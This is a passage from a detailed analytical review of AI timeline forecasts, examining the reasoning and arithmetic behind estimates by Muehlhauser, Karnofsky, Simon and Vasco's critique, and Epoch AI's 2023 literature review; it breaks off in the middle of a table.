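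His objections to the hardware method itself are stronger. In the examples he took from AI Impacts, the earliest estimate had brain-equivalent hardware already available for about $3 an hour, and the latest date was 2087. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by many orders of magnitude, and at Cotra's assumed rate of price decline, each factor of ten moves the date by about eight years.

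Hardware alone is also not enough. Muehlhauser pointed out that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a tiny robot able to find its own energy and build a home with others. Better algorithms can make up for weaker hardware, but he saw no clear way to extrapolate improvements in them, and every allowance for software he had seen seemed to rest on intuition. His objection has held up well, since the main error in Cotra's later model was its assumed rate of algorithmic improvement.

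Muehlhauser warned that surveys and hardware extrapolations, which gave similar dates, are not fully independent. The extrapolations of Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil had been famous for years, and experts may have had them in mind when they answered surveys. If so, a review that treats the two as separate evidence counts the hardware argument twice. He offered this as an impression, and the one relevant piece of data points weakly the other way. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 37% of respondents included faster hardware, but respondents' choices had no relevant correlation with the dates they gave. Someone could still repeat a well-known date without believing that hardware is decisive.

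The individual forecasts have a similar problem. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, sorted the 65 public statements in AI Impacts' database by origin:

- five came from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971;
- 18 came from a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, many of them on the same mailing lists;
- 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012.

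These make up 46 of the 65, or about 70%. (Muehlhauser's page gives the remainder as 29, but it must be 19.) The collection's origins may explain the pattern. MIRI commissioned it and had also created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, belonged to the 1990s group. Muehlhauser thought that people with contacts in machine learning might have found quite different forecasts.

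Kruel's interviews are included in both the public statements and AI Impacts' survey table, so comparisons between the surveys and the statements use some of the same evidence on both sides.

### An interval of 10 to 120 years

Muehlhauser answers the question in his title with "Very little." His own 70% interval for the time to HLMI was roughly 10 to 120 years, or from about 2026 to 2136. He didn't use a formula to produce this interval, and he called it unstable because on another day he might have said 15 to 90 years.

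He set the lower end partly by considering what AI could not yet do, such as plan at several levels or remember things for a long time, and guessing the shortest route to a machine that could. He had never seen anyone base such a guess on much more than intuition. He didn't say how he divided the other 30% of his probability. An even split would mean a 15% chance of HLMI within ten years, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that he "confidently" predicted there would be none. He probably put most of the 30% beyond 120 years.

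He also doubted whether arguments determine people's timelines at all. He had sometimes changed a person's mind about one consideration, such as how to allow for AI's small budgets in earlier decades, but this rarely changed when they expected transformative AI. He suspected the same might be true of his own forecasts. The doubt applies to reviews as well, because a reviewer can survey the evidence carefully and then state a number that doesn't depend on it.

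### How Karnofsky reached "at least 10%"

Karnofsky explains in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that he chose a 20-year window because philanthropy often takes so long to pay off that a funder should treat even 20 years as urgent. He also calls it quite plausible that transformative AI is more than 100 years away. His 10% probability is therefore a minimum for setting priorities, compatible with a median date in the next decade or the next century. He held it with "moderate robustness" and was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would give a probability of at least 1%.

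The survey of the most cited scientists implied at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2024 (median) or 2034 (mean), and Karnofsky considered HLMI a mostly stricter milestone than transformative AI. But he put little trust in the survey. The respondents had answered off the cuff, and they might have been unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early, or might have overlooked how fast the field's funding and staff were growing, which would make their dates too late.

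He gave more weight to what he learned from Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, then at Google Brain, and Jacob Steinhardt, a PhD student at Stanford. He had met them through the charity evaluator GiveWell and through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He described them as relatively junior and not representative of AI researchers. Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

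Much of the argument depended on whether human-level AI needs a very large number of specialised insights or only a few general ones. Karnofsky thought the question was open, but that recent progress had strengthened the case for a few. In the ImageNet image-recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Deep learning, the general approach behind this progress, had also transformed speech recognition and helped a machine beat a top Go player. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality would be enough for transformative AI.

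The three advisers and three other early-career researchers were meanwhile writing a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and AI could not. It was unclear whether the list was long or whether any problem on it required decades of trial and error, and many of the problems might share solutions. Together, the researchers' estimates suggested a 10% or greater chance of transformative AI within 20 years. These estimates are the most direct source of Karnofsky's figure.

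Karnofsky gave two reasons for thinking that his 10% estimate was more than a guess. He could distinguish 10% from lower probabilities, and gave 5% or less, for example, to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years. He also named findings that would have made his estimate much lower, such as a longer and more varied list of problems, or lower odds from the advisers. He wrote that he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%, but this argument is weaker because it supports 10% only if that is the right place to start. He would have had little reason to start there without the six researchers' views.

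Muehlhauser's historical work gives some reason for caution about this method. He concluded that he might well have believed the overoptimistic forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s if he had studied AI for less than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists such as the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky. He thought he would probably have been more sceptical after more than 40 hours. Karnofsky had spent a fair amount of time on the question over a year, but he too depended on a few researchers he knew well. He accepted that Open Philanthropy might have believed the early forecasts, but argued that researchers had been fairly cautious since the 1970s, so the old mistakes were only a small reason to discount what they said in 2016.

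### What a reader could check

Karnofsky went through his argument and set out which parts an outsider could verify.

| Part of the argument | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Surveys and hardware trends | All of it, though he thought it could not justify the estimate alone |
| Recent progress in deep learning | The results, but judging their importance takes expertise |
| Whether a few general insights might be enough | Only with deep expertise or access to experts |
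| The list of open problems | Nothing, since it was unpublished |
| The researchers' probabilities | Only his statement that together they pointed to 10% or more |

Publishing the list would not have solved the problem, because readers would still have had to trust that the advisers were strong researchers, knew what others in the field were doing, and reported it accurately. The only ways Karnofsky could think of for readers to reach his view of the list were to become experts or to build close relationships with advisers of their own.

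He accepted this limit for several reasons. The decision to publish belonged to the researchers. A broader panel would have required leading scientists to spend a lot of time on speculative work unlikely to help their careers, and assembling one might have taken years or proved impossible. He also thought it would be a mistake to discard the most detailed discussions available to him just because the participants were friends. Finally, Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", accepting a high risk of failure for a chance of a very large benefit, so it could act on a 10% chance without first convincing outsiders.

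Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers outside its circle to discuss its plans and background views, making a particular effort to reach sceptics. Of these, 25 agreed, about three quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. They raised fewer strong objections than Karnofsky expected, but most had not thought much about the risks of advanced AI, and a few prominent people who seemed likely to be highly sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

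These are good reasons for a funder, which only needed to know whether the chance was too small to matter. Ten years later, 10% by 2036 looks too low, if anything. But in 2016 an outside reader had to accept the figure largely on the word of six researchers, three of whom Karnofsky did not name.

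## Open Philanthropy's overview of arguments and expert views, 2021

In 2016 Karnofsky asked readers to trust the judgement of six researchers he knew. He and his colleagues also presented their arguments to AI researchers and economists, but too vaguely for anyone to find the flaws. They therefore spent several years producing technical reports and commissioning outside reviews. Karnofsky, by then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, summarised the findings in *AI Timelines* on 7 September 2021 and noted that many of the reports were Open Philanthropy's own. He published the essay on his personal blog, Cold Takes, as part of a series arguing that this could be the most important century in human history.

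Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. In 2016 he had estimated at least 10% within 20 years, so the reports had barely changed his forecast for 2036. But he could now cite published work and was willing to give estimates for later dates.

Karnofsky now defined transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". He focused on PASTA, his name for AI that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA is close to the first of his three alternative criteria from 2016, AI that could do the work of human scientists.

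### The two sources that give dates

Karnofsky's essay contains a table of nine works. He took probabilities for transformative AI from only two of them, the 2017 survey by Grace and colleagues and Cotra's biological anchors report. Cotra's model used inputs from a third, Joe Carlsmith's report on the brain's computing power.

| Source | By 2036 | Date for about 50% | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | 2060 | About 70% |
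| Biological anchors | More than 10% | 2055 | About 80% |
| *Karnofsky's own estimate* | More than 10% | 2060 | About two-thirds |

The survey is the closer match, but Karnofsky did not trust it much. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, he pointed out another inconsistency besides the gap between HLMI and full automation of labour. Respondents expected AI research to be automated in about 2104, more than 40 years after HLMI, although HLMI would by definition have to be able to do AI research. He concluded that they "simply weren't thinking very hard about the questions", and called the survey consistent with his own view but potentially not very informative.

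This is a fair reading, but it casts as much doubt on the early answers as on the late ones, and his table gives numbers only for the early ones. He says of the late ones only that slightly different questions produced much later estimates. The omission matters because the question about AI research is arguably the closest of the three to PASTA. A system that automates science would have to automate AI research too, so a respondent who expected AI research to be automated in 2104 should not expect such a system in 2060.

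Karnofsky found biological anchors the most informative forecast available. He liked that people could examine and dispute each assumption separately, whereas an intuition that AI is getting more impressive is hard to critique. Two months later, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) said he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had raised but still found the method useful. Bounding timelines is a more modest use of the model than the 2021 table suggests by listing three probabilities without a range.

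### Four objections to any early date

The other six works address a different question, which Karnofsky called the burden of proof. Many people find the idea of transformative AI this century so wild that they would want extraordinary evidence before forecasting it. He tried to turn that reaction into specific arguments and assess how strong each one was.

Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asked whether the world economy could grow by 30% a year, ten times its modern rate. He built on a model by his colleague David Roodman, who had extrapolated growth from 12,000 years of economic data.

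| Objection | Work consulted | What Karnofsky concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Any given century is unlikely to be the most important | An essay making this argument, and a response to it | This century is unusual even before considering AI |
| Researchers have tried for decades and failed | Semi-informative priors | 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, so an early arrival shouldn't be too surprising |
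| The economy doesn't change that fast | Roodman's model and Davidson's growth report | Past trends imply explosive growth by 2043–2065, and economics gives no good reason to rule out transformative AI this century |
| People have always overhyped AI | Muehlhauser's 2016 history of forecasts | Hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, and people often exaggerate how bad it was |

Karnofsky said the first objection came close to his own biggest source of hesitation. He put the chance that this century is the most important at 15–30%. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that a particular century is the most important is only between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation could last for billions of years, it is below 1 in 10 million.

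He replied that humanity might have a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which would give each century about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. His own figure is still more than 100 times higher. To close the gap, he pointed out that the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and that AI research is less than a century old, but he did not calculate how much of it these facts close. The objection applies mainly to the larger claim about the fate of civilisation. Someone could reject that claim and still expect AI to automate science by 2060.

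Semi-informative priors bear more directly on the date. Karnofsky described Davidson's probabilities as lower than his own "but not much lower". That is true for 2036, but Davidson's figure is 13% against Karnofsky's 50% for 2060, and 20% against about 67% for 2100. Closing the 2100 gap means moving from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 2 to 1, which would take evidence about AI itself that is eight times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2100 as if it does not. For 2060 the factor is about seven. Evidence of that strength is not extraordinary, so Karnofsky's main point that decades of failure don't create an enormous burden of proof still holds.

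Karnofsky conceded more to the objection about economic growth. If AI were about to transform the economy, one might expect growth to be speeding up already, and in the richest countries it was not. He thought this a reasonable argument, especially against dates of 2036 or earlier, but replied that growth has accelerated over most of history, so the steady rates of the last two centuries may be a temporary pause. Roodman warned that his growth model could not fully accommodate a change as sudden as the industrial revolution, and that its projection only made an upswing in the next century more plausible. Karnofsky therefore used the model to answer the objection, not to forecast PASTA.

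### How the sources became one estimate

Karnofsky gave no formula for deriving his three probabilities from these works. One way to check for an unstated formula is to assume he averaged the probabilities from biological anchors and semi-informative priors, with a fixed weight *w* on biological anchors.

For 2100, the two sources give 80% and 20%. Solving 80*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 67 gives a weight of about 78% on biological anchors. His table has no biological anchors figure for 2060, but interpolating linearly between 50% in 2055 and 80% in 2100 gives about 53%. Solving 53*w* + 13(1 − *w*) = 50 then gives a weight of roughly 90%. The 2036 figure doesn't narrow down the weight, because almost any mix of the two sources gives "more than 10%".

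| | 2060 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | About 53% (interpolated) | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's estimate | About 50% | About 67% |
| Weight on biological anchors needed | About 90% | About 78% |

On these figures, his estimate is not a fixed mix of the two, because a weight of 78% would have given 44% by 2060. But this result depends on the interpolated value for 2060. Cotra's curve climbs steeply until about 2050 and then flattens, so interpolating along a straight line probably gives too low a value. If the true value were 60%, a weight of 79% would fit 2060 and almost exactly fit 2100.

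Karnofsky thought biological anchors was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, partly because researchers might find a much more efficient route than brute-force training. This was a reason to move the dates earlier. But he also had "an intuitive preference" for erring on the conservative side, related to the burden-of-proof arguments. He didn't quantify either adjustment, but his best guesses were "similar to those of Bio Anchors", though slightly later.

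The semi-informative priors seem to have influenced him only through that preference for caution. This is closer to how Davidson meant people to use them than averaging would have been. The drawback is that readers can't reproduce his result. They also can't work out how he weighted the sources by checking which one his result most resembles, because that would wrongly suggest he relied mainly on the survey.

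### What the outside reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy had obtained outside opinions on most of its reports, which is the clearest improvement over 2016.

| Report | Outside review |
|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Machine-learning researchers; published |
| Computing power of the brain | Neuroscientists; reviews not published, though notes on more than 20 conversations with experts are |
| Semi-informative priors | Academics who study probability and uncertainty; published |
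| Explosive growth | Economists; published |
| Roodman's growth model | None, though the explosive growth report covers much of it |
| Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts | None |

Karnofsky acknowledged significant disagreements in the reviews, and some reviewers rejected a report's conclusion outright. He said that none of them seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus of experts or literature, and that the "most important century" hypothesis "seems to have survived all of this". Avoiding such a contradiction is a low standard, since he also said that no field of experts existed that could form a consensus.

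The economist Benjamin Jones praised the balance and clarity of Davidson's growth report but thought that growth of 30% a year was very unlikely. Davidson had argued that since growth had already risen about tenfold, from 0.3% to 3% a year, another tenfold rise was possible. Jones replied that the ratio depends on an uncertain starting point. The rise was a hundredfold if ancient growth was 0.03%, and infinite if it was zero. He thought the historical record reliably shows only an increase of about three percentage points. He added that growth of 30% a year would make people about 1,000 times richer in 25 years, which would require replacing most equipment and infrastructure despite opposition from the people who own it or work with it.

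His main argument was that bottlenecks limit growth, meaning the things people still want but can't produce more efficiently. When an industry becomes very productive, its prices fall and it shrinks as a share of the economy. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet agriculture has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Self-driving cars would remove the driver, but adding more of them would not make journeys faster. Similarly, an AI with a brilliant theory might have to wait years for someone to build a particle collider to test it.

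Davidson conceded that the ratio was sensitive and said he would give it less weight. But he pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's argument to dismiss 3% growth. He also described how output could grow without new infrastructure. Average income was about $10,000 a year, and some people already consumed more than $1 million of goods and services. If AI gave everyone that standard of living within 18 years, growth would average about 30% a year.

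Neither of them could settle the matter with existing data, but the disagreement affects what Karnofsky's dates mean. If Jones is right about bottlenecks, AI could automate scientific research, and so count as PASTA, without raising growth to the 20–30% a year that Cotra's definition requires. Davidson himself put the chance of AI-driven explosive growth this century at only "at least 10%", combining a probability of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough with a probability of more than one-third that explosive growth follows. These are minimums, so they don't contradict Karnofsky's two-thirds, but they leave considerable room for human-level AI to arrive without explosive growth following.

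Two other economists reviewed the final version of the growth report. One put the probability of explosive growth at about zero, while the other accepted that it could happen but doubted that it would last. Reviewers of the semi-informative priors report objected more to expressing such deep uncertainty as a single probability than to Davidson's 8%. One thought such a simple model was least reliable for early dates, which mattered most to Open Philanthropy. Reviewers of the biological anchors report disagreed most about how much computation an AI needs to learn long, difficult tasks, and some thought Cotra's assumptions were too pessimistic.

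### Acting without a consensus

Karnofsky expected many readers to accept his individual arguments and still feel uneasy, so he wrote out a sceptic's case in five steps. The sceptic finds the claims too wild. To him, believing that one lives in the most important century looks like self-delusion. He doesn't trust himself to assess arguments on such strange subjects, including arguments for lowering the burden of proof. He sees the people discussing these subjects as a small, homogeneous and insular group who may be telling themselves a flattering story and supporting it with charts. He will therefore wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

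Karnofsky sympathised with the first four steps and agreed that the discussion was too small and homogeneous, but he rejected the last step. The relevant knowledge is spread across AI, neuroscience, economics, history and philosophy, and no job or qualification makes someone an expert on the whole question. He did not want to leave it to AI researchers either. He compared this to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change, since they have some of the relevant knowledge but their business is not forecasting. He was also unsure that the subject suited an academic field, since it seemed closer to predicting an election than to political science.

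Karnofsky gave three reasons for acting anyway, the first being that there might not be time to wait. In early 2020 there were few COVID-19 cases, but anyone who extrapolated their growth could see the danger, and waiting for everyone to agree would have wasted the most valuable weeks. This reason assumes that transformative AI could arrive soon, which a sceptic could dispute, but it requires much less than Karnofsky's full estimate. Even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 would make it reckless to spend 20 years building a field first.

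His second reason was that publicity might be the best way to find out if he was wrong. Any experts with devastating counterarguments might think the subject too silly to discuss until more people took it seriously. This is a sensible reason to publish, and the growth report did draw a detailed rebuttal from Jones. It is a less convincing reason to promote the hypothesis, because a claim can gain supporters and funding faster than it gains competent critics.

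The third was about habits of reasoning. Before Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky worked at GiveWell, which recommends charities with strong evidence such as randomised trials. People told him that this standard would exclude some of the best opportunities to do good, and he came to agree. Someone who ignores every idea without a robust consensus behind it will never be among the first to act on an important one. He accepted "some risk of self-delusion and insularity" in order to act early.

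These reasons support acting on an uncertain estimate, which is mostly how Karnofsky used them, but they don't make transformative AI more likely by 2036. In hindsight, the main model Karnofsky relied on probably gave dates that were too late, although the sceptic had suspected a close-knit group of talking itself into dates that were too early.

### The 2022 critique

Simon and Vasco wrote the most detailed examination of the essay, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, for a "red team" contest to find flaws in influential work. They posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. They found his probabilities reasonable and his sources broadly representative, but criticized several aspects of how he presented them.

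Simon and Vasco wanted a clearer definition of transformative AI, since nobody could check whether a "qualitatively different future" had arrived. They suggested a list of criteria or a single measurable condition such as Cotra's growth rate. Karnofsky had noted in a footnote that his sources all forecast something at least as capable as PASTA, so their probabilities should be slightly too low for PASTA itself. He did not think this was a major issue. Simon and Vasco mostly agreed that the probabilities would be too low, but they asked him to justify why this was not a major issue, since the difference might be large if PASTA could come much earlier than HLMI or AGI.

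They also asked how he had derived his estimate from the sources, and suggested that he state how much weight he gave each one, in numbers or in words. They combined the survey, biological anchors and semi-informative priors themselves to check whether his result was at least plausible. They fitted a curve to each source's probabilities for 2036 and 2100 and gave more weight to narrower curves.

| Source | By 2036 | By 2100 | Weight |
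|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 18% | 80% | 65% |
| Survey of AI researchers | 25% | 69% | 30% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 18% | 5% |
| *Weighted average* | 19% | 74% | |

This weighting favors whichever source is most confident that AI will arrive between 2036 and 2100, because a curve fitted to two points is narrow when the probability rises steeply between them. But a more confident source is not necessarily more accurate. Davidson's report gets only 5% of the weight because it puts most of its probability on later centuries or "never", although nothing in the method shows that it is less reliable.

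The check was also lenient. For 2100, the fitted curves ranged from 18% to 80%, so almost any estimate would have fallen within the range. For 2060, they ranged from 11% to 42%, which excludes Karnofsky's 50%. Simon and Vasco attributed this to the curves being less accurate in the middle, and they were probably right. Their curve for biological anchors reaches only about 40% by 2060, whereas Cotra gave 50% by 2050. Applying their weights to the sources' own figures for 2060 gives about 50%, which matches Karnofsky's estimate.

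They also pointed out that Karnofsky's table omitted the range Cotra considered defensible. She thought someone could reasonably put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 anywhere from 2% to 45%, and the median date anywhere from 2040 to 2090. Karnofsky discussed the model's uncertainty elsewhere in the series, but the table alone shows a median of 2055 with little sign that it could move by decades.

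Simon and Vasco counted six of Karnofsky's nine sources as Open Philanthropy's own. They suggested adding Metaculus forecasts and other surveys, and asked whether he had missed research published in Chinese. They did not check whether any of this would have changed his estimate. The Metaculus forecasts would have made it earlier, since their median for AGI was 2055 on the day he published and had fallen to 2040 by 29 May 2022. Simon and Vasco also worried that publicising short timelines might encourage developers to race, but they thought Karnofsky's essay was more likely to lengthen people's timelines because his dates were later than those on Metaculus.

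They judged the reports' reviewers credible based on their positions and did not analyse the reviews. Their list of reviewers gives some support to the sceptic's complaint about insularity, because of the seven people who reviewed the biological anchors report, one was anonymous and at least four worked on AI safety or at organisations concerned with it.

Simon and Vasco had asked in an early version of their critique why nobody seemed to have reviewed Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts. Karnofsky's only change in response was to add a note confirming that it had not been reviewed. They still wanted to know why. Karnofsky did not add the weights they had asked for.

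## Epoch's 2023 review and its two weighted averages

*Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) appeared sixteen months after Karnofsky's essay. It put ten forecasts into one table and weighted them by how far eight Epoch AI staff members said they trusted each one. Epoch published the weights, the individual answers and the code, so readers can redo most of the calculation, which they could not do with either of Open Philanthropy's reviews. The weighted average of the five model-based forecasts has a median date of 2089, and that of the five judgement-based forecasts has a median of 2045.

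### The ten sources

Epoch AI required forecasts to be well explained and expressible as probabilities. This rule excluded Kokotajlo's forecast and also Roodman's model of economic growth, because Roodman had not explicitly forecast AI. Leaving out Roodman's model was reasonable, but it made the outside view look more uniform than it is. All three outside-view models in the table have medians after 2100, while Roodman's projection, also an outside view, pointed to explosive growth around the middle of this century.

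The review also contains no market data. A reader asked about this on *Literature review of TAI timelines*, the forum post announcing the review. Sevilla (2023) replied that deriving a full forecast from interest rates would require several assumptions, such as how fast the economy would grow after transformative AI, and that he knew of nobody who had done it.

The models were as follows.

| Model | View | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
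|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Inside | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Outside | 6% | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Outside | 3% | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | Outside | 4% | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Brain emulation | Inside | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| *Reported average* | | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

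The judgement-based forecasts came from two groups of forecasters, two individuals and one survey. The Metaculus figures pool the predictions of 314 users as of 11 October 2022.

| Judgement-based forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
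| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| *Reported average* | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

### Insights, emulated brains and economic phases

Three of the models appear in none of the earlier reviews. One of them, the insights-based model, treats AI as the product of a limited number of major discoveries. It counts past discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1990s neural-network design for handling sequences such as text, and fits a straight line to the number made since 1945. It then combines this rate with a probability distribution for the share of the necessary discoveries already made. The result depends heavily on that distribution and on the straight line. Epoch AI points out that the line is too optimistic if researchers found the easy insights first, and too pessimistic if a growing field finds them faster.

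The brain-emulation model estimates when a different technology will arrive, a computer simulation that reproduces how a whole human brain works. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that this needs enough computing power, a project able to pay for it, a way to scan a brain in sufficient detail, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working program. He ran the model 100,000 times with random values for the uncertain quantities and recorded when the last requirement was met in each run. The median date was 2064, and the chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4%.

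Those figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough for emulation. Epoch AI's table gives an 88% chance by 2100, but only 80% of runs ever succeed, so the 88% must be the probability given eventual success. Counting the failures would reduce it to about 70%, and the 25% for 2050 to 20%. With a different set of data on computing costs, 51% of Sandberg's runs failed, so there is no median date. Sandberg warned against taking the 20% failure rate as a serious estimate and described the model's inputs as his own guesses. Robin Hanson's main complaint, in *Computing cost floor soon* on Overcoming Bias, was that an earlier version of the model had computing costs approaching a permanent floor by about 2040. Sandberg's revised paper includes a variant without a floor.

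The phase-transitions model is based on Hanson's own work, which divided economic history into foraging, farming and industrial phases, with world output doubling roughly every 100,000, 1,000 and 10 years respectively. In Metaculus' *Phase transitions and AGI*, a contest essay, Ege Erdil counted 8.9 doublings in the foraging phase, 7.5 in the farming phase and about 10 so far in the industrial phase. He assumed that each phase has a constant but unknown chance of ending with each doubling, and estimated that chance from the historical record.

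Erdil used a simulation, but under his assumptions the probability that the industrial phase lasts at least *x* more doublings is (26.4/(26.4 + *x*))², where 26.4 is 8.9 + 7.5 + 10. For two doublings this is 86%, which leaves the 14% chance of a transition that he reports. If output doubles every 20 years, counting from 2022, the chance of a transition is 3% by 2030, 10% by 2050 and 24% by 2100. Erdil put the probability that AI would cause the transition at about 65%, and thought AGI would follow soon after if something else caused it.

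Epoch AI's figures of 3%, 8% and 21% are close to these results. But its table also gives 2042 as the year this model's probability reaches 10%, which is impossible if the probability is still 8% in 2050. Based on the formula, the 2042 date appears to be the mistake.

### Weights and the linear average

To set the weights, Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. For the judgement-based forecasts, it asked how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this question, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. It scaled each staff member's answers to add up to one, then averaged them across the eight staff members.

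The scaling discards important information about how much someone trusts the models overall. Someone who gives two models a 60% and a 30% chance of being right ends up with the same relative weights as someone who gives them 4% and 2%. The second person thinks both models are almost certainly wrong, but the average doesn't reflect that opinion.

Next, Epoch AI fitted a gamma distribution to each forecast, so that it had a complete curve to work with even where the original gave only two or three probabilities. It combined the models' curves with a linear average, which multiplies each probability by its weight and adds the results. With the table's figures for 2050, this is:

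0.50 × 47% + 0.28 × 11% + 0.16 × 8% + 0.03 × 8% + 0.03 × 25% ≈ 29%

Epoch AI reports 27% rather than 29% for 2050 because it averaged the fitted curves, which don't pass exactly through the printed numbers. Cotra's biological anchors model, which has half the weight, contributes 23.5 of the 29 percentage points.

The same calculation gives 6% for 2030 and 51% for 2100, compared with the reported 8% and 54%. The 2030 difference is only two points, but it shows that the fitting matters. The highest printed figure for any single model in 2030 is 8% and the others are lower, so an average of the printed figures must be below 8%. At least one fitted curve must therefore be higher in 2030 than the figure printed for that model.

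Epoch AI justified the linear average by treating the five models as alternatives. The overall probability of transformative AI is then the sum, across the models, of the probability that a model's assumptions are true multiplied by the probability of transformative AI if they are. This is valid if exactly one of the five sets of assumptions is true.

The five models are not exclusive alternatives. As Daniel Eth pointed out in the comments on Sevilla's post, brain emulation is a separate route to transformative AI, which could succeed whether or not training large neural networks does. If the two routes are independent and have a 47% and a 25% chance of success by 2050, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%. An equally weighted average gives 36%, so averaging lowers the probability when adding a second route should raise it. The error is small here because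 brain emulation has a weight of 0.03. Sevilla replied that many of the other models implicitly allow for emulation. That is true of the outside-view models, but it makes it even harder to treat the five as exclusive alternatives.

A bigger problem is that semi-informative priors and phase transitions have 44% of the weight between them, although both authors offered their results as starting points for updating. Erdil described how he would update on biological anchors. He agreed that the world looks most like one in which transformative AI is two to five doublings of output away. But raising his probability of a transition within two doublings from 14% to 50% would require evidence about six times as likely if the transition is that close as if it isn't, and he thought the available evidence was much weaker than that. Someone who accepted his starting point but found the evidence from AI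 stronger could reach a median in the 2050s or 2060s. Epoch AI's method can reflect that view only by putting less weight on the starting point.

### The geometric mean of odds

Epoch AI combined the judgement-based forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which it described as following "forecasting best practices". These forecasters had already considered all the evidence they knew about, so the reason for averaging the models linearly did not apply.

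The method converts each probability into odds by dividing it by its complement, so 60% becomes 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. It then raises each figure to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. For 2050, in the order of the table, this gives:

1.50^0.40 × 1.70^0.23 × 1.50^0.17 × 0.79^0.12 × 0.67^0.08 ≈ 1.34

Odds of 1.34 correspond to a probability of 1.34/2.34, or 57%, which matches the reported figure.

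The choice between the two methods matters most when some forecasts are close to zero or one. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which favours the linear average, gives the example of two experts who put the chance of an event at 1% and 10%. The linear average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% because it gives more influence to the expert who is nearly certain. In Epoch AI's table, the judgement-based forecasts are too similar for the choice to make much difference. Averaging them linearly would have given the same 57% for 2050, and 85% instead of 88% for 2100.

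### Two medians, 44 years apart

Epoch AI never combined the two averages. Vasco Grilo commented on Sevilla's post that the midpoint of 2089 and 2045 is 2067. He also asked how much weight each kind of forecast should get, but received no answer there.

Epoch AI described the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgements as roughly "posterior-forming", meaning that the models provide a starting point and the judgements are where people ended up after considering everything else as well. Merging the two averages would therefore count the models twice. On this reading, the judgement-based average of 2045 is closer to an overall forecast than the model-based average of 2089, which is only one input to it.

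The gap between the two averages looks smaller when measured in evidence than in years. Raising the probability of transformative AI by 2050 from 27% to 57% takes evidence that is about 3.6 times as likely if it arrives by then as if it doesn't. Epoch AI could not tell whether the forecasters had found such evidence, had dismissed the outside-view models, or had accepted the models' reasoning but changed the inputs. It suspected that most were relying on recent progress in machine learning.

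Publishing two averages also makes it easy for others to quote whichever they prefer as Epoch AI's forecast, though neither was one. Epoch AI wrote that the weights were a rough measure of relative trust, did not necessarily reflect its staff's own timelines, and should not be read as exact probabilities. It also warned about the mixed definitions and the interpolated values. It called the review "descriptive rather than evaluative" and gave readers a tool for entering their own weights.

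### What happens with one person's weights

The table below shows how much the averages depend on whom Epoch AI asked. It applies each person's weights to the printed probabilities, using a linear average for the models and the geometric mean of odds for the judgements.

| Respondent | Weight on biological anchors | Models, by 2050 | Models, by 2100 | Judgements, by 2050 |
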